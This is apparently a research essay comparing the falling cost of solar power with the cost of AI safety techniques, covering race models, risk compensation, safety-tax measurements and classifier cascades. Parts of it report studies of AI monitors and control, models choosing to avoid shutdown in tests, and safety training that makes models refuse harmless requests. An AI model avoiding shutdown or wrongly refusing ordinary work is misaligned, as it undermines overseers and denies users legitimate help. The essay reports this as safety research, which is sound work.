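Governments' plans would not cut emissions enough to bring warming back below 1.5°C by 2100. Warming will pass that level, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary of its latest assessment, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The quickest realistic way back below it by 2100 would require emissions 45% below 2025 levels by 2035, but the new pledges, which only about two-thirds of countries have submitted, would cut them by 11 to 15%. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*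 (2026) reports that warming is on track to reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges. The 1.9°C estimate that Rowan cites for the Glasgow pledges is lower, probably because it also counts promises to reach net zero decades from now.

Countries are installing clean energy faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, but their pledges remain far too weak. If pledges depended only on the price of technology, they should be rising much faster.

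### Cement, steel, aviation and the evening peak

Cheap solar electricity helps much less in industries that need something other than electricity. Pakistan's cement makers use it to run their machinery but still burn fuel to heat their kilns. Even an electric kiln would leave more than half of the emissions, because heating limestone to make cement releases carbon dioxide.

Most steelmakers use coal to strip the oxygen from iron ore. They could use hydrogen made with clean electricity, but this hydrogen is expensive. In 2025 ArcelorMittal dropped plans to convert two German steelworks, although the government had offered it €1.3 billion toward the cost.

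Batteries are too heavy to power long flights, because a kilogram of jet fuel holds about 40 times as much energy as a kilogram of lithium-ion battery. Cleaner liquid fuels exist, but they cost at least twice as much as ordinary jet fuel and supply less than 1% of the fuel airlines use. Since switching would raise an airline's fuel bill, cheaper solar panels have not given airlines a private reason to switch.

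Solar power also stops at sunset. Pakistan has largely ended its daytime power cuts, but the government had to bring back evening cuts in the 2026 fuel crisis. Jones and colleagues note that supplying electricity around the clock requires spending more on batteries than on panels. Large factories need more power than rooftop panels can provide, so they still depend on a grid that takes years to expand.

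Borrowing is often the most expensive part of adopting clean technology in poor countries, and trade doesn't lower interest rates there the way it lowers the price of solar panels. The International Energy Agency has found that financing a large solar farm costs more than twice as much in developing economies as in rich ones. In Ethiopia, only 5% of adults have borrowed from a bank or used a mobile money account, so most people couldn't spread the cost of an electric car over several years, even if it saved them money in the end.

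### Low cost and low profit

Brett Christophers, a geographer at Uppsala University, argues in *The Price Is Wrong* (2024) that economists have paid too much attention to the cost of renewable electricity. Companies build power plants to make a profit, and solar and wind farms often earn modest and unpredictable returns, well below what oil companies expect from drilling. In his view, renewables have therefore depended on government support even where they are the cheapest source of electricity. He concludes that governments should build and own much more of the electricity supply.

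His argument rests on how electricity markets set prices. Solar farms in the same region produce at about the same time, so the more of them there are, the lower the price when they have power to sell. For example, a solar farm might need $44 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs and give investors a reasonable return. Midday electricity in its region sells for $60 now, while there is little solar power, but would sell for $35 once there is a lot. A developer that expects many rivals would expect to fall $9 short and may not build, even though it could supply electricity for less than the current price.

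Events in China and India support his argument. The rush before China's guaranteed price ended suggests that developers cared a great deal about secure revenue. By late 2025, Indian developers had won auctions for more than 40 gigawatts of renewable projects whose power no electricity distributor had agreed to buy. Their bids were low, but they couldn't raise money to build without a customer.

One reply is that a levelised cost already includes a return for investors, so a cheap project with a reliable buyer is profitable by definition. Customers should also want a competitive industry to earn low profits. Investment has kept growing despite low profits, and the International Energy Agency expected solar to attract about $450 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of energy project. Christophers can answer that state-owned companies build much of China's capacity and that investors elsewhere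 usually rely on long-term contracts, many backed by governments.

Batteries weaken Christophers's argument, because a solar farm with storage can sell in the evening, when prices are higher. The argument also has less force where customers buy panels for themselves, because it applies to companies that sell electricity. A Pakistani household that uses its own solar power saves the 40 rupees it would have paid the grid, whatever the wholesale price.

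Where it does apply, the remedy need not be expensive. In the example, a government could guarantee the developer $44. When the market price is $35, customers would pay the remaining $9, but their total of $44 would still be less than the $60 they would pay without the solar farm. The guarantee shares a saving among people in one country. A government has a selfish reason to provide it even if other countries don't, so low profits in the electricity market aren't evidence of international free riding.

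### The remaining loss

Solar panels and batteries now require much less sacrifice to add because their costs have fallen, at least in sunny places where grid electricity or imported fuel is expensive. The cost of acting there has dropped below the private benefit, as it did for the later countries in the ten-country example, so a Pakistani farmer has reason to replace a diesel pump even without a treaty.

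Retiring fossil fuels can still be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of the ten countries has installed all the solar power it wants and has one old coal plant left. Closing the plant early would cost the country 5 in lost profits, unpaid debt and help for the workers, and would give each of the ten countries a benefit of 1. A country that closes its plant alone loses 4, though each would gain 5 if all ten closed theirs. Cheap solar power has reduced this loss by lowering the cost of replacing the plant's electricity, but someone still has to bear the rest.

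Germany spread the loss among its taxpayers by promising up to €4.35 billion to the owners of lignite plants that must close by law. Poorer countries can't easily afford that. In Pakistan the loss is falling largely on customers who can't leave the grid, and the government is trying to shift some of it back to solar owners. Countries that depend on selling coal or oil stand to lose much more.

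## Arguments and models on whether cheaper safety could spread restraint in AI

Cheap solar power made it much easier to add clean energy than to close coal plants, and cheaper AI safety may similarly make it easier to add safeguards than to secure restraint. The hope is that developers and governments who pay for AI safety early could lower its cost until others adopt it out of self-interest. Whether that would work depends on whether "safety" means a safety technique, a safer design or restraint.

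A safety technique is an addition to a system the developer was going to build anyway, like carbon capture at a cement works. One example is a program that monitors an AI agent and blocks dangerous commands. A safer design replaces the dangerous system and does the same job, as a solar farm replaces a coal plant. For example, a drug company might use a narrow program that only predicts how molecules behave instead of a general-purpose agent that can run its laboratory. Restraint means forgoing or slowing a profitable activity to reduce a risk to others. An AI developer shows restraint by delaying a system or by not building or releasing it, as a utility does by closing a coal plant that still makes money.

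The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer AI system compared with a less safe equivalent. *Safety tax functions* expresses it as a percentage of capability spending, so a developer that spends $100 million on capability and $10 million on safety pays a tax of 10%. The tax covers only the use of a safety technique or a safer design. A developer that exercises restraint by forgoing the system gives up everything it would have gained from it, which is usually far more.

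Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* similarly distinguishes better safety techniques from a bigger "safety budget". Better techniques provide more safety for each unit of usefulness a developer gives up. A bigger budget means the developer is willing to give up more usefulness, in the extreme case by not training or releasing a model. Developers with better techniques won't necessarily be willing to give up more usefulness.

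Several writers compare AI with climate change. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent most of their career on climate, looks for lessons for AI safety, while *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the two problems are fundamentally different. Hale's theory is about climate, and he did not propose applying its three conditions to AI. That application is an inference from research on AI safety.

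### Hale's three conditions applied to AI

The incentive from joint goods is strongest when an unsafe system would harm its buyer. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) points out that nobody would pay much for a car without working brakes. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives self-driving cars as a case where the safety tax may be small or even negative, because buyers want both safety and performance.

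But customers often can't judge how safe an AI system is. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare this to aviation software, which passengers can't inspect. They also note that faulty brakes can injure pedestrians, who didn't choose the car. A technique that stops a model from helping someone make a weapon mostly protects people who will never be customers, so the developer gains little from it. Developers gain even less from restraint, unless they fear that their own systems would harm them.

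AI developers show preference heterogeneity, since some worry more about safety than others. A worried developer might pay for a technique while it is still expensive, like country A in the ten-country example. But these differences may make restraint harder. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* points out that if developers disagree about the danger, the one that expects the least danger will press ahead. Differences between states don't make restraint easy either. Chatham House (2026) observes that countries chasing growth won't accept the friction of regulation, and that rivals can't trust each other to limit their military capabilities.

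Safety techniques could plausibly have increasing returns, because once one laboratory has worked out a method and published it, others can copy it without repeating the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes AI safety research as having large upfront costs and considerable spillovers. In that respect, it is closer to the laboratory research that made solar panels cheaper than to learning by doing.

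Lowering the cost of AI safety is difficult because AI systems keep changing. Solar manufacturers spent decades getting better at making the same product, but a safety technique that works on this year's model may fail on next year's. Suppose a technique gets 20% cheaper each year for a given model, but each year's new model is 30% more expensive to make safe. The cost of protecting the latest model would then rise by 4% a year, even though the research was succeeding. Hale's conditions therefore apply fairly well to techniques that protect customers, less well to techniques that protect strangers, and hardly at all to restraint.

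### The case for making safety cheaper

Askell and colleagues argue that many AI companies would like to take fewer risks than competition allows. Each fears that a rival will reach the market first if it stops to test its product. The paper lists five things that would make it easier for companies to cooperate:

- They trust each other to take precautions.
- They gain a lot if everyone does.
- They lose little if a rival does not.
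- They gain little by cutting corners themselves.
- They all suffer if everyone cuts corners.

Cheaper safety mainly reduces what a company gains by cutting corners. OpenAI's article, which shares two authors with the paper, says that making precautions cheaper and easier would reduce the temptation to ignore them. It compares this with USB connectors, where manufacturers have little reason to depart from the standard because a different connector wouldn't fit most devices.

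Askell and colleagues list several costs of developing AI responsibly. A company may have to pay for testing and research, lose its lead while doing that work, limit what the product can do, or give up revenue by refusing to build a lucrative system. Cheaper techniques can reduce all of these costs except the last. Their definition of responsible development includes being willing to delay a release or abandon a project, so cheaper techniques would achieve only part of it.

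They also concede that being first may not be worth much. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is true of AI, companies already lose little by waiting and have less reason to race.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue for public spending on safety because companies and governments can free-ride on each other's work. Free-riding need not prevent this work if there is what economists call a privileged group, a few actors who gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. The United States or China, for example, might fund safety research for its own protection and benefit everyone else. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that a great power acting alone could also provoke its rivals to race to develop AI.

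Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, suggests that insurers could fill the gap. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, that covers the catastrophic risks of a few major companies. It would have to pay for a disaster at any client, so it would have a reason to fund research that all of them could use. In the ten-country example, one missing payment of 0.5 held up seven later countries, and an insurer could make that sort of payment. Trout doesn't expect the industry to set up such an insurer voluntarily and thinks governments would have to require the insurance.

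Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows how competition can encourage safety. In his model, one company provides a language model to at least two competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model makes each firm cheaper to run but sometimes gives bad advice, which costs the firm money. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/N^β

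Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive mistakes are, N is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces mistakes. With β = 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve the cost of its mistakes.

A firm that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Competing firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The company that provides the model may spend too little, because its safety work helps every firm but it receives only part of the gain through the fees it negotiates. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, although strict ones reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

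Early public spending could solve the provider's underinvestment. But the model applies only to frequent, minor errors, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that more safety data never makes an AI system less useful, so it is of little help in analyzing a technique that slows a system down or prevents it from doing profitable work. None of the firms in the model considers doing without AI for the sake of others.

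### A developer that adopts the technique but won't stop

An invented example shows how a lower safety tax can change one decision but not another. A developer expects to earn 100 from releasing a model. The model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, which would cost the developer 200 in damages and lost business and cost everyone else 5,000. A safety technique would reduce the chance to 2%. It costs 10 at first, in computing and lost performance, and later research cuts that to 5.

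| Developer's choice | Its expected result if the technique costs 10 | Its expected result if the technique costs 5 | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the technique | 90 | 90 | 250 |
| Release with the technique | 86 | 91 | 100 |
| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The technique saves the developer 6 in expected losses, so it is worth buying at 5 but not at 10. Halving the tax therefore leads a selfish developer to reduce the expected harm to others from 250 to 100 without a treaty, which is how Hale's argument is supposed to work.

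The developer still does not intend to stop. Releasing the model with the technique brings it 91 and imposes an expected loss of 100 on others, so if customers gain no more than they pay, holding the model back would leave everyone together better off by 9. Cheaper safety has even made restraint slightly more expensive, because the developer would now give up 91 instead of 90. If a rival would release a similar model anyway, the developer would give up the money without removing the danger.

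A safer design could change this. Suppose the developer could build a narrower system that carries no risk of disaster and earns 60. Choosing it over the general model would cost the developer 31. If research improved the narrow system until it earned 95, the developer would switch without being asked. So cheap alternatives that do the same job can lead developers to give up a particular dangerous system, but they can't make developers willing to give up the job itself.

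### Computing prices and the safety tax

Jensen and colleagues study a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Each can also cause a disaster that hurts them all. They describe performance p and safety s as

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety, α and β measure how well each responds to more computing power, and A and B are constants. The variable s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The safety tax is represented by θ, and the higher θ is, the more each gain in performance reduces safety.

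In the model, cheaper computing makes identical developers safer if θ is less than α/β and more dangerous if θ is greater. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles its computing for both purposes. Its chance rises to about 91.5% if θ is 0.5, but falls to about 88.3% if θ is 1.5, even though it uses twice as much computing for safety.

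This supports research to reduce the safety tax. If θ is high, cheaper computing works against safety, and research that brings θ below the threshold would reverse the effect. The result also shows that falling costs don't help in themselves. Unlike the learning curve for solar panels, which makes the clean option cheaper, the one for computer chips makes both safe and dangerous AI cheaper.

Subsidies have less intuitive effects. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as anyone wants, because its rivals can't keep up and it can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can do harm by making the race closer. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising the most safety-conscious developer typically helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes everyone less safe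 if it is only somewhat more so.

These results offer little support for Hale's idea that early movers attract followers. The safest outcome comes from one developer getting so far ahead that the others no longer matter, whereas solar power spread because others joined in. The model also can't test restraint, because its developers have to race. Jensen and colleagues suggest extending it to let developers leave the race.

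### When safety encourages greater risks

People may respond to a safer product by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975, for example, the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more recklessly. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this may already have happened in AI. Training models on human feedback makes them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

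The post shows how this can happen with only one developer. The developer chooses a capability level C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the developer values that outcome at C + k, where k is the value of a world without the AI. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, if that is positive.

With k = 2 and safety work S = 4, the developer chooses a capability of 2 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61%. If others double the safety work to 8, the developer chooses a capability of 6 and the chance falls to 47%. The extra safety work makes catastrophe more likely because the developer triples capability in response.

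That result depends on the formula and on the developer being able to build whatever it wants. If nobody knows how to build a system with a capability above 1, the developer chooses 1 in both cases, and doubling the safety work raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 78% to 88%. A commenter on the post thinks AI is in roughly this situation now, with developers holding back so little that safety work can't lead them to go much faster. The post's author agrees that there isn't much restraint at present but thinks this could well change once more powerful systems offer larger gains and dangers.

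Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* reaches a similar conclusion from a model with several competing companies. In its example, a breakthrough makes many AI systems cheap to align, and companies then build more powerful systems until the risk is as high as before. If the companies are already going as fast as they can, safety improvements always reduce the risk. An improvement is more likely to lose part of its benefit than to increase total risk, which the post considers possible only under restrictive assumptions and highly unlikely in practice.

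In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) apply the idea to two rival states racing to deploy a military technology. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or in some cases deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that waits long enough can deploy a perfectly safe version, but its rival may win first. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which the paper calls enmity.

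In one of their numerical examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state has a lead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster each time, both states hold back while the gap lasts, and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back, but both would use the most powerful version if they drew level. Below about 17%, they use it at every stage. So reducing the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% makes a disaster more likely overall. Only a much larger reduction would make the race safer than it was before the reduction.

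The effect arises because the two states were being careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that making the riskiest technologies safer achieves less than expected, or backfires, when states are not yet deploying them. If the states already deploy those technologies at every opportunity, each safety improvement helps. In the model, reducing enmity often makes a disaster less likely and never makes one more likely.

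The paper's result about laggards also implies that leaders do not always reduce risk by letting others catch up. Helping a laggard catch up can reduce the risk if enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology, because it may otherwise gamble on an unsafe version. But if the laggard is too weak to compete, or the rivalry is only moderate, the same help can increase the risk by drawing it into the competition.

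### Why a larger danger may not stop a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Two players each decide when to deploy. The winner takes almost everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. Tan concludes that under these conditions, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race.

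A simple version shows why. The prize is worth 50, and each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. The table gives a player's expected result at a 10% and a 4% chance of catastrophe if the first deployment ends the race.

| What happens | 10% chance of catastrophe | 4% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| This player deploys first | −50 | 10 |
| The rival deploys first | −100 | −40 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

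If the rival is about to deploy, this player gains 50 by going first, whichever column applies. A catastrophe ten times as severe would make both results much worse but leave the difference at 50. At a 10% risk, both players may therefore race even though each expects a loss from doing so. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. He also argues that smaller disasters won't be effective warnings, because the prize for winning would remain.

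This argument depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If each player trusts the other to wait, waiting is the better choice at a 10% risk, because a payoff of 0 is better than −50. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the same holds for players who have not yet started racing. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

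A new safety technique can help or hurt in this example, depending on whether the players would otherwise have held back. Suppose it reduces the risk from 10% to 4%. If the players were going to race anyway, their combined expected result improves from −150 to −30. If they had been holding back, it falls from 0 to −30, because deploying first is now worth 10, so each player wants to do it.

Tan's remedies change the rewards instead. Private liability would make a developer pay for the danger it creates, and his model requires a penalty equal to the harm a catastrophe would do to both players. Sharing the prize would make it less important to be first. In the example, an equal split would give each player 25 regardless of who deployed, so neither would gain by getting ahead. After an extreme catastrophe there might be no court left to enforce liability, but Tan argues that it can still deter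 developers beforehand.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes another way to reward restraint. The laggard in a race stops pursuing the dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. The arrangement can enforce itself because the laggard keeps learning and could start racing again if the leader stopped sharing. Cash payments may not work, since a leader that gets far enough ahead no longer needs to pay. When the rewards for winning are high, though, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

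These proposals give a developer or state some of what it would lose by stopping, which cheaper safety techniques don't do. The climate equivalent is a payment to close a coal plant rather than a cheaper solar panel.

### Objections to the comparison with solar power

A household that buys solar panels still gets electricity, but a state that gives up a powerful AI system loses an advantage over its rivals. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that this makes AGI a permanent prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing eventually leaves fewer fish to take, and a damaged climate makes pollution less worthwhile, but the prize for building AGI first doesn't shrink. In the post's account, each player's best outcome is always to race while the other holds back.

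The post raises a strong objection to its own argument, which is that a developer that races is less likely to solve the problem of controlling its system, and wins nothing if it loses control. If enough decision-makers believed this, racing would look like a poor bet and mutual restraint could become stable. But convincing them would require evidence about the danger rather than cheaper safety. The post also attributes climate cooperation to growing damage and repeated dealings between countries, and leaves out the falling cost of clean technology. Its argument therefore counts against using cheap safety techniques to stop a race, but it doesn't show that developers would refuse a safer design that gave them the same advantage.

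Buyers can measure the electricity from a solar panel, but nobody has an equally good measure of how safe an AI system is. Without a standard unit of safety, economists can't fit a learning curve to its price, and customers can't easily find the cheapest supplier. Redwood Research argues that companies under pressure from employees, regulators or the public will choose whatever satisfies those people, which may not be what reduces risk most. A company could adopt a cheap technique that impresses outsiders but does little to reduce risk. Redwood partly addresses this by favouring techniques that outsiders can test. It thinks checking whether AI control works, meaning whether it prevents harm even from a model trying to cause it, is easier than checking whether a model has good intentions.

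States also find it hard to verify each other's restraint. Nuclear tests shake the ground and leave traces in the air, but a developer can train a dangerous model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. *Why AGI is not like climate change* suggests monitoring large amounts of computing power, one of the few visible inputs to AI development. A promise not to build a system requires such inspection, but adopting a cheap safety technique out of self-interest does not, which is an advantage of Hale's approach.

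Some safety research also advances AI capabilities, and some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement. A safety method that makes a model more useful is a joint good, and it spreads more easily because developers will want it. But a government that shares the method with a rival may also be sharing a military advantage. A method that makes AI agents more reliable may also make a dangerous agent worth deploying, whereas cheaper solar panels don't make coal plants more powerful.

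Another objection is that climate damage builds up from everyone's emissions, while a single careless AI developer might cause a catastrophe alone. Jensen and colleagues include this in their main model by multiplying together each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 65%. That falls to 18% if nine of them adopt a technique that reduces their own chance to 1%, and to just under 10% if the tenth adopts it too.

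Partial adoption can still greatly reduce the risk if the holdout is no more dangerous than the other developers were before they adopted the technique. If the holdout has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the technique reduces the total chance of a disaster only from 81% to 54%. This case could be closer to reality, because the developers most likely to refuse a cheap technique may also be the most reckless. A holdout undermines restraint even more, because a developer that ignores the others' restraint may also win the market.

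Finally, AI may advance too quickly for cheaper safety to spread restraint. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that the first World Climate Conference took place in 1979, and solar power took decades of work to become cheaper than coal. *Why AGI is not like climate change* expects that AGI could leave only years. But developers can copy a published safety technique within weeks and without building factories, so its price could fall faster than the price of solar panels did. Fast copying doesn't help restraint in the same way, because rival states would still have to build trust and agree on inspections, and the loser would have no second chance if someone won the race outright.

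## What AI safety techniques cost and who has adopted them

If AI safety can spread the way solar power did, safety techniques should get cheaper as developers use them, and later developers should then adopt them out of self-interest. Several techniques have become much cheaper since 2022, mostly because researchers redesigned them. One of them, training on human feedback, is now a routine part of building a chatbot. But developers adopted it because it made their products more useful, so its adoption is weak evidence that they would use a technique that mainly protects other people.

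### Units of cost

A solar panel has a price per watt, but the safety tax has no standard unit. Most researchers measure lost performance. They test a model on harmless problems before and after safety training and record the drop:

tax = max(0, score before − score after)

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use this definition, which counts the tax as zero if the score rises.

Safety also takes computing power, and it matters whether the developer pays for it once, during training, or on every request. A training run that costs $1 million adds a tenth of a cent to each of a billion requests, and less as use grows. A monitor that increases the computing for each request by 10% does so however many requests there are.

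Wrongly refusing requests makes a model less useful to customers. A model that has learned to refuse questions about poisons may also refuse to tell a parent which houseplants are toxic. Researchers often test for this with harmless requests that look dangerous, so the refusal rates they report are much higher than ordinary users would see.

Delay may be the most important drawback of safety work for a developer in a race, but few developers publish figures for it. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Some of that work also made the model more useful, so only part of the six months counts as safety tax.

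### Why feedback training spread

In feedback training, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used this method in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The training lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests, which the InstructGPT paper called an "alignment tax". OpenAI greatly reduced the loss by mixing some of the model's original training into the feedback stage (Canale, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, 2026).

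The method also required little computing. Feedback training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train its predecessor, GPT-3. It improved the product so much that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers therefore had good reason to adopt the method even if they had no interest in safety.

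Feedback training could even improve the performance of larger models. Canale cites a study in which it lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. It describes work in which feedback training harmed translation and reading comprehension, and merging models reduced the harm to a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss, because existing studies measure different parts of the trade-off. The gains in the larger models are a reason to prefer that approach.

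Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, attribute the spread of feedback training to its moderate cost, its compatibility with other kinds of training, and the fact that it makes models better at following instructions. They also note that it depends on people recognising good answers, which people can't always do. In Hale's terms, feedback training has strong joint goods, because the developer gets a better product along with whatever safety the training provides.

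### The loss of reasoning ability

The tax reappeared with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an open model, s1.1-32B. Training it to reason had raised its average score on three mathematics and science tests from 41% to 63%, but also its share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. They then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

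The researchers tried two sets of training examples. In DirectRefusal, the model gives a short, fixed thought and refuses. In SafeChain, it reasons at length first. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the reasoning score, while SafeChain reduced both by less. Training on eight advanced chips took only 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, so the safety tax was mainly the loss in performance, which was as much as 31 percentage points.

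The table shows these results alongside those of two later attempts to reduce the loss. Each study used its own models and tests, so scores can be compared only within a study.

| Study and method | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 | 39.6 | 99.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
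| Xie and colleagues, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 38.3 | 99.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, DirectRefusal reworded | 57.8 | 48.7 | 38.3 | 96.3 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the training examples weakened reasoning because other models or people had written them in a style unfamiliar to the model being trained. They had the model reword each example and trained it on the new versions, keeping the original where the new version was rambling or contained comments on the task instead of a response to it. The loss of reasoning fell from 39 points to 9, while safety dropped by only 3. With another set of examples, however, rewording recovered only 3 points of reasoning.

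Sun and colleagues trained their models on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, the computer works out one adjustment to the model that would improve safety, *g_s*, and another that would improve reasoning, *g_r*. If the two conflict, meaning that *g_s* · *g_r* is negative, the method replaces the safety adjustment with

*g_s* − (*g_s* · *g_r* / |*g_r*|²) *g_r*

This removes the part of the safety adjustment that would undo progress in reasoning. For example, if moving east improves reasoning and the safety adjustment points north-west, the model moves only north.

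Their 7-billion-parameter model lost less than a point on reasoning after safety training, and a 14-billion-parameter one gained half a point. But the training also raised the smaller model's refusal rate on harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones from 5% to 48%. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22% but made the model slightly less safe. The reasoning scores in the table appear to belong to the version that refused 48%, so a developer that looked only at those scores would think safety training had barely made the model less useful.

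### Safety in the main training run

Most safety training comes after a model has learned from a huge collection of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did some of it during that first stage. They generated about 15 million documents, including invented news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The generated documents in which the AI behaves well made up about 1% of one model's training text.

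The researchers tested the models with questions that offered a choice between a good action and a bad one, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. On questions without matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had gone through the usual later training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first still chose the bad action 34% of the time and the second 9%.

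The added documents reduced average performance on seven capability tests by at most 4 percentage points. A full training run took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on one advanced chip, so 1% more text would add roughly 200 hours, not including the generation of the documents. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the run brought most of the benefit, so a developer can try the method without restarting training.

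Tice and colleagues have released their data, so later developers don't have to pay to create it. Catalytic cooperation needs this kind of spillover. But even a 4-point loss could matter to a company competing for the top of a ranking, and the test measures only a small model's answers to written questions, not how a large model would behave with real tools.

### Cheaper classifiers, but no learning curve

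Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. They require extra computing for every request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model, even after Anthropic reduced the overhead by building them from a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

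*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares that design with three newer ones. The first is a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. The second is a cascade, in which a check that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that needs more. The third, the production system, is a cascade whose first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to signals that the main model computes anyway. The production system gives the best protection of the four designs. It uses about a fortieth of the computing of the single classifier and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

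A cascade saves so much because few exchanges get the full check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fully checking every exchange adds 24% to the computing bill. If a first check adds 0.5% and sends one exchange in 50 to the full check, the two checks together add about 1%.

This is the clearest fall in the cost of a safety technique, but it isn't a learning curve. Four designs from one company over about a year are too few to show a steady relationship, and a learning curve also requires a measure of cumulative use. If use had doubled five times while the cost fell fortyfold, the learning rate would be 52%. If it had doubled ten times, the rate would be 31%. The savings also came from redesigning the system, which is research rather than learning by doing. Use may still have helped, since real traffic shows engineers where the classifiers waste computing power or refuse too much.

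The studies of reasoning models don't form a series either, because each used different models, examples and tests. A proper series would record each year what it costs to bring the latest models up to a fixed level of safety.

Canale measured something related, which is how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes with a model's size. The formula resembles the learning curve:

*B* = *aN*^α

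*B* is the effort, *N* is the size of the model, and *a* is a constant. If the exponent α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than size. Canale found no earlier paper that had measured α directly. In public data on small text classifiers, α was 0.60 for the computing needed to make them resist deliberately altered inputs. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computing for this, which is a smaller share of its budget.

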